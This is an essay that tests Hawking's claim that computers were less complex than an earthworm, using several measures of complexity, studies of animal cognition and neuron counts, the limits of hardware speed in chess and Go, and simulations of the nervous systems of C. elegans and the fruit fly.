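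Moravec largely agreed with Hawking about why computers seemed unintelligent. He thought arithmetic had misled people about how powerful the machines were. A computer adds numbers using as few switches as possible, whereas a person doing sums uses tens of billions of neurons that evolved for seeing and moving, and manages about a digit a second. An early computer could therefore do the work of thousands of clerks and still be far too weak to recognise objects in a picture.

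Moravec also noted that computers improved enormously between 1960 and 1990, but the ones AI researchers used did not. As funding fell, researchers moved from machines costing $10 million to ones costing $10,000, so a typical AI program ran on about 1 MIPS throughout. At Moravec's rate, 1 MIPS corresponds to 1,000 neurons, a tenth as many as an earthworm has. Hawking's remark was therefore about right for the machines used for most AI research, but it was several years out of date when he made it.

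### Meanings of "complexity"

Because Hawking's lecture set complexity apart from speed, a fair test of it should leave speed out. There are several ways to do this.

The Pentium II had 750 transistors for each of the earthworm's 10,000 neurons. A neuron does more than a transistor, so the comparison depends on whether it does as much as 750 of them. A textbook circuit for adding two 32-bit numbers uses almost 900 transistors. If a neuron does as much as one such adder, the worm and the processor are about level, although the chip can use its adder hundreds of millions of times a second. A desktop with 32 megabytes of memory also had about 270 million memory cells, each with its own transistor. If those are counted, a neuron would have to do as much as about 27,000 transistors for the worm to match the desktop.

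**Parts working at once.** All of the worm's neurons can be active at the same time, while the Pentium II could start at most three instructions per clock cycle. By this measure, which fits Hawking's later point about the brain's many processors, the worm was thousands of times more complex. But the measure ignores how fast each part works, so it is a poor guide to what a machine can do.

The worm has 250,000 connections if each neuron has 25 synapses, and ten million if each has 1,000. The processor's 7.5 million transistors have three main terminals each, which makes over 20 million connection points. The chip has more connections in total, but each neuron is linked to far more other parts than a transistor is.

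**Possible states.** A system that stores *n* bits can be in 2^n different states, so comparing the number of possible states means comparing memory. At Moravec's figure of one byte per synapse, the worm stores between 250 kilobytes and 10 megabytes, less than the memory of an ordinary desktop in 1998, not counting its hard disk. Of these measures, this is the closest to Hawking's for DNA, which also counted bits. It ignores what the bits are for, so a memory full of random digits counts the same as one of the same size full of programs.

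One measure of complexity is the length of the shortest full description. You could describe the worm's wiring by naming the target of each synapse, and picking one neuron out of 10,000 takes about 13 bits. The list would be between 400 kilobytes and 17 megabytes, which would fit on an ordinary computer's disk.

A genome can also serve as the description. Moravec pointed out that the few hundred million bits in an insect's genome are enough to specify the connections of each of its hundred thousand neurons, and that these connections seem to be fixed from birth. The human genome has only a few billion bits for 100 billion neurons, far too few to list the connections. He concluded that the human brain starts out as mostly regular structures, which learning then shapes. Much of the description of an adult brain therefore has to come from experience.

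Hawking's own measure gives strange results when applied to whole animals and plants. The earthworm's genome has about a billion letters and the human genome about three billion, so a worm would be a third as complex as a person. An onion, with around 16 billion, would be five times as complex as a person. At two bits per letter, the worm's genome comes to 250 megabytes, roughly the disk space that Windows 98 needed when it came out three months after the lecture.

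**Specialised structure.** Anatomists often call a brain complex if it has many distinct regions. In *Comparative neuroanatomy suggests repeated reduction of neuroarchitectural complexity in Annelida*, Heuer and colleagues (2010) compared the brains of 22 species of segmented worm, including the common earthworm (12 specimens). Some roaming marine bristle worms have mushroom bodies, paired structures that insects use for learning and memory. The earthworm has none, and its brain has no clearly separate compartments. Heuer and colleagues think that the common ancestor of worms and insects had a fairly elaborate brain, and that earthworms and others lost it because it did not benefit them in their way of life. A Pentium II had more specialised parts than the earthworm's brain, with separate units for arithmetic, for fetching data and for predicting which instruction would come next.

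The lecture's claim is clearly true only if complexity means the number of parts working at once. It could also be true if complexity means the total number of parts, provided a neuron counts as enough transistors. On the other measures, the computer was ahead or the two were too close to rank.

Moravec gave each animal a MIPS rating based on the smallest general-purpose computer that could mimic its behaviour, but he notes that the animal cannot mimic the computer. He estimated that humans do general calculation at less than a millionth of a MIPS. A worm rated at 10 MIPS is not equivalent to a 10 MIPS computer, because nobody can give it a new program.

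### What an earthworm can do

Earthworms can do more than Hawking's remark might suggest. Charles Darwin spent much of his last book, published in 1881, on their behaviour. Weir describes in *What It's Like To Be A Worm* how Darwin hung pieces of raw and roasted meat over his worms overnight to see which they preferred. Darwin also noticed that worms busy with one thing ignored disturbances that would usually affect them. He took this as a sign of attention, which he thought "indicates the presence of a mind of some kind".

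Darwin's best-known trials examined how earthworms drag leaves into their burrows to plug the openings. A leaf goes into a narrow hole more easily with its pointed end first. Of 227 leaves that Darwin pulled out of burrows, worms had drawn in 181 by the tip, 20 by the base and 26 by the middle. Rhododendron leaves are often narrower at the base, and worms drew in about two-thirds of those by the base. To rule out a habit that had evolved for particular plants, he cut narrow triangles out of writing paper and rubbed them with fat to protect them from the damp. Worms pulled in 62% of 303 triangles by the sharpest corner. The bases of those triangles were mostly clean, so the worms had apparently not tried that end first.

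Darwin concluded that worms judge the shape of an object by touch and have some intelligence. Later experimenters doubted this. Hanel in 1904 and Mangold in the 1920s found that worms respond to chemical differences between the tip and the stalk of a leaf, so taste could explain many of their choices. Taste is a weaker explanation for the paper triangles, but a worm might produce a similar result by grabbing at random and keeping whatever slid in most easily. Darwin's evidence against this was that the bases of the triangles were clean, which suggests that the worms had not tried pulling them in by the base.

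In 1912 the American psychologist Robert Yerkes tested whether earthworms can learn by putting one in a T-shaped maze. One arm led to a dark, damp shelter, and the other to sandpaper and an electric shock. Within 20 to 100 trials, the worm usually turned towards the shelter. Yerkes then cut off its front segments, which contain the brain, and it still chose correctly. His main results came from a single animal, but in 1920 Heck trained a larger group and found that worms could learn the maze even after he had removed their brains.

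If a worm can learn a maze without its brain, that is a reason to base the comparison on the 10,000 neurons of the whole nerve cord rather than the 1,600 of the brain. But these worms may not have learned the maze at all. Ressler and colleagues showed in 1968 that a shocked earthworm gives off a mucus that other worms avoid. In a T-maze, this mucus would mark the arm with the shock, so a worm could avoid that arm without remembering anything. Rosenkoetter and Boice tested the idea in 1975 and concluded that such secretions could account for much of the apparent learning in mazes. The evidence for simpler kinds of learning is better. Ratner and Miller, for example, reported in 1959 that earthworms began to react to a vibration after it had repeatedly come just before a bright light.

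The smartest commercial robots that Moravec described in 2000 ran on 10 MIPS, the worm's rating by his own rule. They could follow a few landmarks that an engineer had chosen for each stretch of a route, but a shifted bar code or a blocked corridor easily confused them. Customers rejected robots that worked for a month and then got stuck in corners or fell down stairs. An earthworm has an easier job, since it doesn't have to avoid hitting people, but it can handle leaves it has never encountered before. The robots failed at least partly because of their programs, which engineers had to tune by hand for each route.

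### Neuron number and ability

In his remark, Hawking assumes that animals can be ranked, with earthworms near the bottom and humans at the top, and that an animal's rank depends on the size of its brain. Neuron counts now exist for hundreds of species, so people can check how well the second assumption holds.

The comparison does not hold well among animals with neuron counts near the earthworm's. The parasitic wasp *Megaphragma* has about 7,400 neurons, fewer than a leech, yet it can fly and find both mates and the tiny insect eggs in which it lays its own. The box jellyfish *Tripedalia cystophora*, which has no central brain, has between 8,700 and 17,500 neurons, plus about 1,000 in each of its four sensory organs. In 2023 Bielecki and colleagues reported that it learns from collisions to judge its distance from obstacles. These animals and the leech have about the same number of neurons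 but live very differently.

Honeybees have between 600,000 and a million neurons, about a third of them in the mushroom bodies, according to Animal Ethics. Researchers have trained bees to choose whichever of two cards shows fewer shapes, and in 2018 Howard and colleagues found that the bees then treated a blank card as fewer than one. A cockroach has about a million neurons, with slightly more in its mushroom bodies than a honeybee has, and a frog has 16 million neurons. Nobody has shown that either can do what the bees did, but that may be partly because far fewer people have tried to train them.

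Elephants are the usual counterexample among large animals. An African elephant has about 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a human. Elephants are intelligent enough to use tools and cooperate, but few people would rank them above humans. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues, who made the elephant count in 2014, found that about 98% of the neurons are in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain best known for coordinating movement. The elephant's cortex has only 5.6 billion, against about 16 billion in the human cortex. Counting only neurons in the cortex, or the equivalent part of the forebrain in other animals, therefore puts humans above elephants.

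The same adjustment helps explain why birds do so well with small brains. A raven's brain weighs about 14 grams, and a chimpanzee's nearly 400. Kabadayi and colleagues (2016) tested ravens with food inside a transparent tube. To get the food, an animal must go round to the open end instead of reaching straight for it. The ravens did as well as great apes. Olkowicz and colleagues (2016) found that neurons are packed very densely in the forebrains of parrots and of songbirds, which include crows and ravens. A blue-and-yellow macaw's brain weighs less than a quarter as much as a rhesus monkey's, but its forebrain has about 1.9 billion neurons, slightly more than the monkey's cortex.

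The total number of neurons does not distinguish clever birds from other animals. A grey parrot, an ostrich and a capybara each have about 1.6 billion neurons. The psychologist Irene Pepperberg taught a grey parrot named Alex to name colours and shapes, to say whether two objects were the same, and to count small sets of objects. Nobody has reported similar abilities in an ostrich. The parrot has more forebrain neurons than the ostrich, but fewer than twice as many, which seems a small difference to explain such a large gap in reported abilities.

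Ranking animals by forebrain neurons also gives an awkward result. Mortensen and colleagues estimated in 2014 that the long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, more than twice as many as a human. Pilot whales may be much cleverer than anyone has been able to show, or their neurons may do less. The reasoning may also be circular. If researchers prefer cortical to total neuron counts because the cortical count puts humans above elephants, then humans' high rank is partly an assumption and cannot be evidence that neuron number causes ability.

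In the largest comparison of animals on the same tasks, MacLean and colleagues (2014) gave two tests of self-control to 567 animals of 36 species. Absolute brain volume predicted scores better than brain size relative to body size. This supports the idea that more hardware helps, but most of the evidence came from primates, which are built alike. Such tests can also miss abilities. Elephants had a poor record at using sticks to reach food, perhaps because an elephant holding a stick in its trunk can no longer smell or feel with it. Foerder and colleagues (2011) instead gave a young elephant named Kandula a large cube, and he rolled it under some hanging fruit and stood on it to reach the fruit.

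People are the best-studied case, because they share a brain design and can all take the same tests. A meta-analysis by Pietschnig and colleagues (2015), covering 88 studies and more than 8,000 people, found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and IQ. Nave and colleagues (2019) found a correlation of 0.19 in 13,608 British adults who took a short reasoning test. Squaring these correlations shows that brain volume predicts about 4% to 6% of the variation in scores. A person whose brain is a tenth larger than average, or about one standard deviation, has an expected IQ only three or four points above average. Men's brains are about a tenth larger than women's on average, with little or no difference in average IQ.

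The research organisation Rethink Priorities reached a similar view when it considered how much weight to give the welfare of different species. It recommends combining neuron counts with other measures, including evidence of what each animal can do. Neuron counts also seem to be most informative about ability when the animals are closely related. An earthworm and a Pentium II have much less in common than a parrot and an ostrich, so even a reliable figure for the worm's computing power would be weak evidence of how intelligently the computer could behave.

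## What faster hardware adds to a program's ability

Hawking granted that computers are faster than brains, and their individual parts are much faster. A neuron takes about a millisecond to fire, while a transistor switches in well under a nanosecond, more than a million times faster. Yet many estimates put a brain and a modern chip at similar numbers of operations per second. This is possible because "speed" can mean latency, the time one step takes, or throughput, the work a system finishes per second. A thousand clerks working side by side each take as long per task as one clerk working alone, but together they finish a thousand times as much work.

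### Few fast parts and many slow ones

Suppose that the brain has 10^14 synapses, that each receives one spike per second, and that each spike is worth one FLOP. The V100 chip's clock ticks about 1.5 billion times per second, and its rated speed implies about 70,000 operations at each tick. The totals are then the same:

- Brain: 10^14 synapses × 1 operation per second = 10^14 operations per second
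- V100: 70,000 operations × 1.5 billion ticks per second ≈ 10^14 operations per second

Even with equal throughput, a brain and a V100 are not interchangeable, because the V100 can run far more steps in sequence in the same time. People can recognise an object in about half a second. If each neuron in a chain takes at least a millisecond, the chain can have at most 500 neurons in that time, so recognition must rely on a huge number of neurons working at once and few working in succession. A V100 completes 500 clock cycles in a third of a microsecond.

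Parallel processors speed up tasks that divide into independent pieces, such as processing the different parts of an image, but not a long calculation where each step needs the result of the one before. By Amdahl's law, if a tenth of a program's work has to run in sequence, no number of parallel processors can make the program more than ten times as fast.

### Why rated speed overstates useful speed

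A computer often runs below its FLOP/s rating because the numbers its arithmetic units need are not ready in time. Carlsmith gives the example of Eugene Izhikevich's brain simulation, which would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store its synaptic weights. His computer did not have that much memory, so the program had to recompute the simulated brain's connections at every time step.

Moravec's ratio of one megabyte of memory per MIPS is a rule for balancing a computer's memory against its speed. Dividing memory by speed gives roughly the time a computer takes to run once through its memory, which is one second at that ratio. Moravec illustrates the rule with Apple's early Macintosh computers, which all ran at half a MIPS. The first, in 1984, had an eighth of a megabyte (a quarter of a second). It seemed very fast but could run only small programs. With half a megabyte (one second), larger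 programs ran at a tolerable speed. The model with one megabyte (two seconds) was almost too slow, and the one with four (eight seconds) was unbearable.

On a modern chip, fetching data takes longer than doing arithmetic on it. A V100 with 32 gigabytes of memory could perform one operation per byte in a third of a millisecond, but reading all those bytes takes about 30 milliseconds, because the chip can fetch only about 10^12 of them per second. To reach the chip's rated 10^14 FLOP/s, a program has to perform about 100 operations on each byte it fetches.

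Many programs do too little arithmetic on each byte they fetch from memory to use a chip's full speed. When a typical language model processes one word for one user, it uses each parameter once, for a multiplication and an addition. If a parameter takes up two bytes, that is one FLOP per byte, and the chip runs at about 1% of its rated speed. Engineers therefore process a hundred users' requests together, so each parameter is used a hundred times per fetch. This raises throughput about a hundredfold, but no user gets an answer sooner.

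A model too large for one chip also has to send data between chips, which is slower still. *State of Brain Emulation* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a review of attempts to simulate nervous systems, reports that peak FLOP/s have grown about threefold every two years, memory bandwidth 1.6-fold and the bandwidth of links between chips 1.4-fold. Over ten years, those rates multiply peak FLOP/s by about 240, memory bandwidth by about 10 and link bandwidth by about 5. The review concludes that memory capacity and links between chips now limit simulations on the scale of a mammal's brain more than arithmetic does. The brain has less of this problem because it stores most of its memory in the synapses that do the computing. Comparing brains and chips by FLOP/s alone therefore tends to overstate the chips' computing power relative to the brain's.

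### What extra speed buys in chess

A slower computer with enough memory gets the same answer as a faster one if it runs the same program for longer, so faster hardware only helps a program get further before a deadline. Chess is a good way to measure how much this helps, because players have limited time and the game has a rating system.

A traditional chess program tries every legal move, then every reply, and so on to some depth, and scores the positions it reaches. One player's turn is called a half-move. There are about 35 legal moves in a typical position, so looking *d* half-moves ahead means examining 35^d positions. Pruning reduces the number. Suppose that the program has found a move that keeps the game level, and then finds that another move allows a reply that wins its queen. It can drop the second move without examining the remaining replies. If it always tries the best moves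 first, the number of positions falls to about

2 × 35^(d/2)

A chess program that looks ten half-moves ahead, with about 35 legal moves in each position, must examine almost 3×10^15 positions if it searches them all. Alpha-beta pruning reduces this to about 100 million when the program considers the best moves first. At a million positions per second, the search then takes less than two minutes instead of almost 90 years. No plausible improvement in the hardware of the time could have matched this change to the program.

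Even with pruning, each extra half-move multiplies the work by √35, or about six. A machine that is *k* times as fast can therefore look further ahead by

log *k* ÷ log √35 half-moves

Doubling the hardware's speed adds 0.4 of a half-move to the program's search depth, and a thousandfold increase adds about four half-moves. If speed doubles every 18 months, as Hawking assumed, the same program searches one half-move deeper roughly every four years.

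Deep Blue used this kind of search to beat Kasparov in 1997. Its designers reported that it examined between 100 and 200 million positions per second, depending on the type of position. With three minutes per move, the formula gives a depth of about 13 half-moves. Kasparov could not have considered more than a few positions per second, or several hundred per move, yet he won one of the six games and drew three. He was clearly much better than the machine at choosing which positions to think about.

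Twenty years later, a program beat a faster searcher by improving that choice. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. For each position, its neural network estimates how promising each move is and who is likely to win, and the search concentrates on the promising lines. AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions per second, while its opponent, Stockfish, then a leading conventional program, examined 70 million. By the formula, that is a handicap of nearly four half-moves. In 100 games at one minute per move, AlphaZero still won 28, drew 72 and lost none. In a 1,000-game match the team published in 2018, it won 155 and lost 6.

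AlphaZero beat Stockfish while probably doing far more arithmetic in total, which it used to judge each position well instead of examining more positions. It ran on four of Google's AI chips, each rated at 92 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which allows up to 4.6 billion operations per position. Stockfish ran on 64 processor threads and had a few thousand clock cycles per position. AlphaZero also gained more than Stockfish from extra thinking time, so the value of additional speed depends on the program that uses it.

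Current chess engines combine fast search with learned judgement. The September announcement of Stockfish 19 (Stockfish, 2026) describes a neural network trained on hundreds of billions of positions, all scored by a network from Leela, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero. On the Elo scale, the usual rating system for chess players, version 19 gains up to 44 points over version 18, which corresponds to scoring about 56% against it. The gain comes from better software, although the training behind it took a great deal of computing.

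### What speed makes possible

Once a program can do a task, a machine ten times as fast can do ten times as much of it per day. Some tasks also have deadlines. A program that could otherwise steer a car safely would be useless if it took a minute to notice a pedestrian.

Speed matters even more for creating programs than for running them, because training takes far more computation. ResNet-152 needs 10^10 FLOP to classify a picture, which a good desktop computer of early 1998 could have done in about half a minute. In practice it would have taken rather longer, because the network's 60 million parameters would not have fitted in an ordinary desktop's memory. The 10^19 FLOP of training would have taken the same desktop a thousand years. A 1998 desktop could therefore have recognised a thousand kinds of object if given the right program, but nobody could have produced that program on it.

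Researchers need many attempts to get a program right, and faster hardware shortens each one. AlphaZero overtook the chess program Stockfish after four hours of training, using 5,000 chips to generate its practice games. A single chip of the same kind would have taken more than two years to generate them. That speed lets a team test an idea in an afternoon and try another the next day. With faster hardware, the team can also train larger models, which tend to be more capable, and let them reason for longer before they answer.

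### A mind that only runs faster

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom defined a "speed superintelligence" as a system that can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. His main example is an emulation of a human brain on fast hardware. He suggested that at 10,000 times human speed it could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon, and that at a million times it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in a working day. The second figure is about right, since eight hours at that speed equals about 900 years of continuous thought. Physical experiments would still take as long as they do now, so such a mind would gain most in subjects like mathematics that need few of them.

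Speeding up a brain emulation depends on latency as well as throughput. Hardware with a million times the brain's throughput could run a million emulated people at normal speed and still be unable to run one of them a million times faster. If an emulation advances in steps of one millisecond, a millionfold speed-up leaves a nanosecond for each step. Light travels only 30 centimetres in that time, so signals could not cross a room-sized computer within one step. Long-distance signals in the brain take several milliseconds, so their emulated equivalents can take several steps to arrive, but the links between chips would probably become a serious obstacle long before the arithmetic did.

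Bostrom's example also begins with a human mind. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge pointed out in 1993 that a dog's mind would be unlikely to reach human insights no matter how fast it ran. Bostrom puts minds of higher quality than ours in a separate category, and running a mind faster does not move it into that category.

### Human thought at 10 bits per second

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimated that people perceive, decide and act at only about 10 bits per second, where one bit is a choice between two equally likely options. They used existing measurements from psychology, competitive games and world records. For each task, they estimated how many different outcomes a person could produce in a given time and took the logarithm. They ignored differences that do not affect the task, such as how hard a typist hits a key.

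An expert typist produces 120 words per minute, or about 10 characters per second. Because English is so predictable, each character carries only about one bit, which makes 10 bits per second. Typists slow down sharply when they have to copy random letters, so they do seem to rely on this predictability. The memory tasks are easier to calculate:

| Task | Information | Time | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
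| Memorising a scrambled Rubik's cube | 65 bits | 5.5 seconds | 12 |
| Memorising the order of a shuffled pack of cards | 226 bits | 12.7 seconds | 18 |
| Memorising a string of ones and zeros | 1,467 bits | 5 minutes | 5 |

The cube result comes from a competitor who inspected the cube and then solved it blindfolded, which separates perception from movement. Such competitors tend to spend about as long looking as turning, which suggests that finger speed is not the main limit. Meister makes this argument in The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*.

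The figure of 10 bits per second is approximate. Scientific American's *The Unbelievable Slowness of Thinking* gives the usual range as 5 to 20, but Zheng and Meister list 28 to 45 for reading, 30 to 50 for recognising objects and 39 for speech, measured from its sounds. They also list about 13 for listening to a talk, calculated from the predictability of the words. These differences are small compared with the gap that interests Zheng and Meister. The colour-sensitive cells of one eye can transmit over a billion bits per second, 100 million times as much as the typist uses.

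Part of their explanation is that the senses work in parallel but thought runs in sequence. People can hear a roomful of conversations but follow only one, and even chess grandmasters consider one line of play at a time. This doesn't explain why thought has to be sequential when the brain has so many neurons. The prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning, has about a billion. Meister told The Transmitter that computational models can make comparable decisions with a few thousand.

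The main objection is that the estimate leaves out unconscious processing. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that counting the signals people use to stand, walk and recover from a trip would give "a vastly higher bit rate", although he found the argument about conscious tasks "pretty airtight". Neith reports in *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought* that Meister accepts in principle that unconscious processing might be much faster but says he has seen no example of it.

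Zheng and Meister try to estimate one kind of unconscious learning. Kittens that grow up seeing only vertical stripes develop a visual cortex that reflects this. The stripes cover about 40 degrees of orientation instead of the usual 180, so a kitten that learned the new range perfectly would gain log₂(180/40), or about two bits. This estimate is weak because it counts only one simple fact about the kitten's surroundings. By comparison, an image-recognition network stores what it learns from pictures in millions of parameters.

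Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, attributes the low rate to what the measure leaves out. Someone solving a Rubik's cube makes only a few choices per second about which face to turn. Each turn also requires precise finger control and constant correction by touch and sight, but the measure excludes these because they do not change which turn the person makes.

The figure of 10 bits per second is a rate of output, which is a poor guide to how much computing goes into each choice. A chess move chosen from 35 legal ones carries about five bits. At three minutes per move, Deep Blue produced about 0.03 bits per second, several hundred times less than a typist, while examining more than 100 million positions per second. The 10 bits per second figure is therefore compatible with both the high and the low estimates of the brain's FLOP/s.

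Zheng and Meister's evidence gives little support to their prediction that machines will excel at every human task "simply because their computing power doubles every two years". A dial-up modem could carry 50,000 bits per second, thousands of times the human rate, and people's abilities clearly do not come from handling information quickly.

### Speed and thought

The history of computer Go is a problem both for sceptics who take fast but unintelligent computers as evidence that machines cannot think, and for optimists who expect machines to think once they are fast enough.

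In 1998, a strong amateur beat one of the best Go programs after giving it a head start of 29 stones. Go has about 250 legal moves per turn, so searching one half-move deeper takes about 16 times as much work, even with good pruning. Doubling the hardware's speed therefore adds only a quarter of a half-move to the search depth. If speed doubled every 18 months, a 1998 program would search about three half-moves deeper by 2016.

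On faster hardware, an early Go program would still have been bad at judging the positions it reached. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and machine learning, no scientist found successful rules of thumb for Go, so programs had to learn that knowledge. Better search methods brought programs up to strong amateur level by the early 2010s. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo, which had learned from records of human games and from playing against itself, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players.

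Fast computers played Go poorly in 1998 because their programs were weak, so their poor play was no evidence that a computer could never play well. Similarly, the lack of intelligence that Hawking saw in fast computers did not show that machines cannot think. But the Go programs of 1998 would not have beaten Lee Sedol even on the hardware of 2016, and there is likewise no reason to expect a program that cannot think to start thinking just because it runs faster. The faster hardware mattered because it allowed DeepMind to train a different program.

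## Simulating a worm's nervous system

If machines fail to behave like animals because they lack computing power, the easiest animal to simulate should be one with very few neurons and a complete wiring map. *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a roundworm about a millimetre long, has both. The adult hermaphrodite has 302 neurons, roughly a thirtieth as many as an earthworm, and biologists published its connectome, the map of its neurons and their connections, in 1986. Forty years later, nobody has built a model that behaves like the worm across the range of situations a real one can handle.

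The worm has a wider range of behavior than its 302 neurons might suggest. It crawls forwards and backwards, follows chemical and temperature gradients, and when food runs out, searches nearby first and then further away. It learns to approach smells that came with food and avoid ones that came with harm, and it has states that resemble sleep.

### Hardware to spare

According to Schons in *Building Brains on a Computer*, a simple model of one neuron takes one to ten million operations per second and 1 to 100 kilobytes of memory. The worm's 302 neurons would therefore need 3×10^8 to 3×10^9 operations per second and at most 30 megabytes. A good desktop computer of early 1998 peaked at about 3×10^8 FLOP/s, which matches the lower estimate. An Nvidia H100 chip, at about 10^15 FLOP/s, is hundreds of thousands of times faster than the higher estimate requires.

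More detailed neuron models would not change this much. The deep networks that imitate a rat's cortical neurons use up to 10^10 FLOP/s each. If every worm neuron needed that much, the whole worm would need 3×10^12 FLOP/s, and one H100 could run about 300 worms. The simulation could also run slower than a real worm and still show whether the model is right. Hardware would be the obstacle only if the model had to track something close to individual molecules, because simulations at that level usually cover no more than a few microseconds.

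Schons also writes that a single chip of the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple neurons. But by his own figures, 2,000 neurons would need at least two billion operations per second, far more than any chip of that decade could do. For well over 20 years, though, ordinary computers have been fast enough to simulate a worm's nervous system.

### What the wiring map leaves out

Limited computer hardware did once slow research on the worm. John White and his colleagues, who made the 1986 map, tried to trace the neurons with a computer that had 64 kilobytes of memory. The computer wasn't powerful enough, so they traced each fibre by hand with coloured pens on printed electron microscope images. The project took 15 years. They found about 5,000 chemical synapses, 600 direct electrical links and 2,000 junctions between neurons and muscles, and they had to piece the map together from several animals.

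The map did not show whether each synapse excites or inhibits the next cell, as the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung pointed out in a book extract published in Scientific American. A model that got this wrong at an important synapse might make the worm stop when it should go. The map also lacked the strength of each synapse. In 2019 Cook and colleagues published new maps that estimate each connection's strength from the number of successive tissue slices it spans. This is a reasonable substitute, since synapse size predicts measured strength in mouse cortex, but it does not directly measure what the synapse does.

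There is also no single correct map. The review by Zanichelli and colleagues reports that 40% to 50% of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age, although mostly the same neurons touch each other in both. The maps alone don't show whether many of those connections matter little or each worm's cells make up for its particular wiring.

The properties of the individual cells are an even bigger gap. The voltage of most of the worm's neurons rises and falls smoothly instead of spiking, so simple models with a firing threshold do not apply. Researchers have to measure how each neuron responds, which Seung notes is harder in *C. elegans* than in a mouse. They have to cut through the worm's tough outer layer, hold the animal still, and record from one or a few cells at a time. Biologists sort the 302 neurons into about 100 types, so nearly every neuron, together with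 its twin on the other side of the body, may need its own model. A human brain has far fewer types relative to its number of neurons, so Seung thinks a connectome would describe a person quite well but a worm badly.

Many signals also bypass the synapses. The worm's genes encode more than 300 neuropeptides, which can drift through the tissue and act on cells not connected to the sender. Randi and colleagues (2023) used light to activate neurons in the worm's head and watched how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often did not go where the wiring map predicted, which the researchers attributed to signalling outside synapses. Carlsmith expected such signals to add little to the brain's FLOP/s, because most are slow and infrequent. Even if he is right, leaving them out could make a model useless. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no simulation of the worm includes neuropeptides.

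A worm's nervous system changes as it learns. Mapping a worm means killing and slicing it, so nobody can compare the wiring of one animal before and after it learned to avoid a smell. Biologists have now mapped about ten worms of different ages, which shows how the wiring develops on average.

Researchers could try to estimate the missing values by recording a living worm's neurons and adjusting the model until it matches the recordings. The best recordings capture only about half of the neurons at once. One large set, from about 60 freely moving worms, covers roughly 150 neurons in the head, with fewer than two readings per second. Doing better is hard because a crawling worm swings its head by nearly twice its own width every second, and the microscope must track each cell as the body bends.

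Simeon and colleagues (2024) trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms to predict the activity of a worm's neurons from their recent past, without modeling the underlying biology. The predictions stayed reasonably accurate for about 20 steps of 0.7 seconds each, or about 14 seconds. Based on how quickly the errors shrank with more data, the researchers estimated that predicting 180 steps, or about two minutes, would take roughly 30 times as much data, from more than 8,000 worms.

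### OpenWorm and its successors

Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* recounts more than 25 years of attempts to simulate the worm. The best-known is OpenWorm, an open-source project that began in 2011. It aims to build a complete virtual worm, from the ion channels in each cell to the movements of the whole animal. One program simulates the neurons, and another simulates the muscles and the body in fluid.

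OpenWorm's simulated worm can make basic movements, but it does not follow chemical or temperature gradients or learn. This is partly because its neurons drive its body but receive no sensory feedback from it. Another problem is that biologists have directly recorded only a small share of the real worm's ion channels, so the project fills in the rest from similar channels in other species.

The most detailed recent model is BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2024. Unlike OpenWorm, it includes feedback from the environment, so the simulated worm senses its surroundings, moves, and then senses the result. The model has 96 muscles and 136 neurons, with 14 types of ion channel, and each neuron is divided into compartments less than two thousandths of a millimetre long. When the team placed a chemical attractant in the virtual environment, the worm zigzagged towards it much as a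 real one does. Removing the synapses, the electrical links or the cells' fibres disrupted activity across the network and impaired the worm's forward movement.

BAAIWorm leaves out more than half of the worm's neurons and performs only one behaviour. The team checked the electrical behaviour of five neurons against recordings from real cells and inferred the others by grouping them with similar ones. An optimiser then adjusted the synapses until pairs of simulated neurons rose and fell together about as much as the same pairs do in recordings. The mean squared error was 0.076, and its square root gives a typical error of about 0.28 on a scale where correlations run from −1 to 1. This is a moderate fit, and it is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be because the optimiser had used the same kind of data. The optimiser was also not constrained to match the transmitter that each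 neuron uses, so the model may produce the right movement through a different mechanism from the worm's.

Another model, modWorm, includes the whole connectome but describes each cell in less detail. In *Neuromechanical Modeling of Nematode C. elegans via Modular Integration and Deep Learning*, a University of Washington thesis, the simulated worm crawls forwards or backwards in response to a touch or to the activation of particular neurons. *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (2026) describes simulating worm neurons on Intel's Loihi 2, a chip designed for networks of spiking neurons, but better hardware cannot provide the measurements that are still missing.

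### Fruit flies

The fruit fly has about 140,000 neurons, more than 400 times as many as the worm, yet simulations of it have made some of the most accurate predictions. Shiu and colleagues (2024) used a connectome of an adult female's brain to simulate more than 127,000 neurons and their 50 million synapses. Each simulated neuron is a simple integrate-and-fire model. The strength of a connection is the number of synapses in the connectome, and whether it excites or inhibits depends on the transmitter that a computer program predicted for each neuron.

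The team fitted only one number, which sets how strongly a single synapse affects the next cell. They chose it so that when the fly's sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second, a neuron that extends its mouthparts fired at about 80% of its maximum rate. They then simulated activating other taste neurons, or touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae, and predicted which cells would respond and which ones the fly would need in order to feed or groom itself. Experiments on real flies agreed with 91% of 164 predictions. One of the predictions, that a little-studied group of taste neurons inhibits feeding, was new.

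How much the 91% means depends on how often a simple guess would have been right, such as guessing that silencing a randomly chosen neuron has no effect. Still, it is a striking result for a model with one adjustable number. Shiu co-wrote the review by Zanichelli and colleagues, which calls the results encouraging but also lists the model's simplifications. The simulated neurons are silent unless stimulated, and the model has no electrical synapses or slow chemical signals. Schons adds that the virtual fly does not fly, learn, sing or socialise. The researchers tested only feeding and grooming, two fairly direct routes from sense to movement, and a wiring map may help most with such routes.

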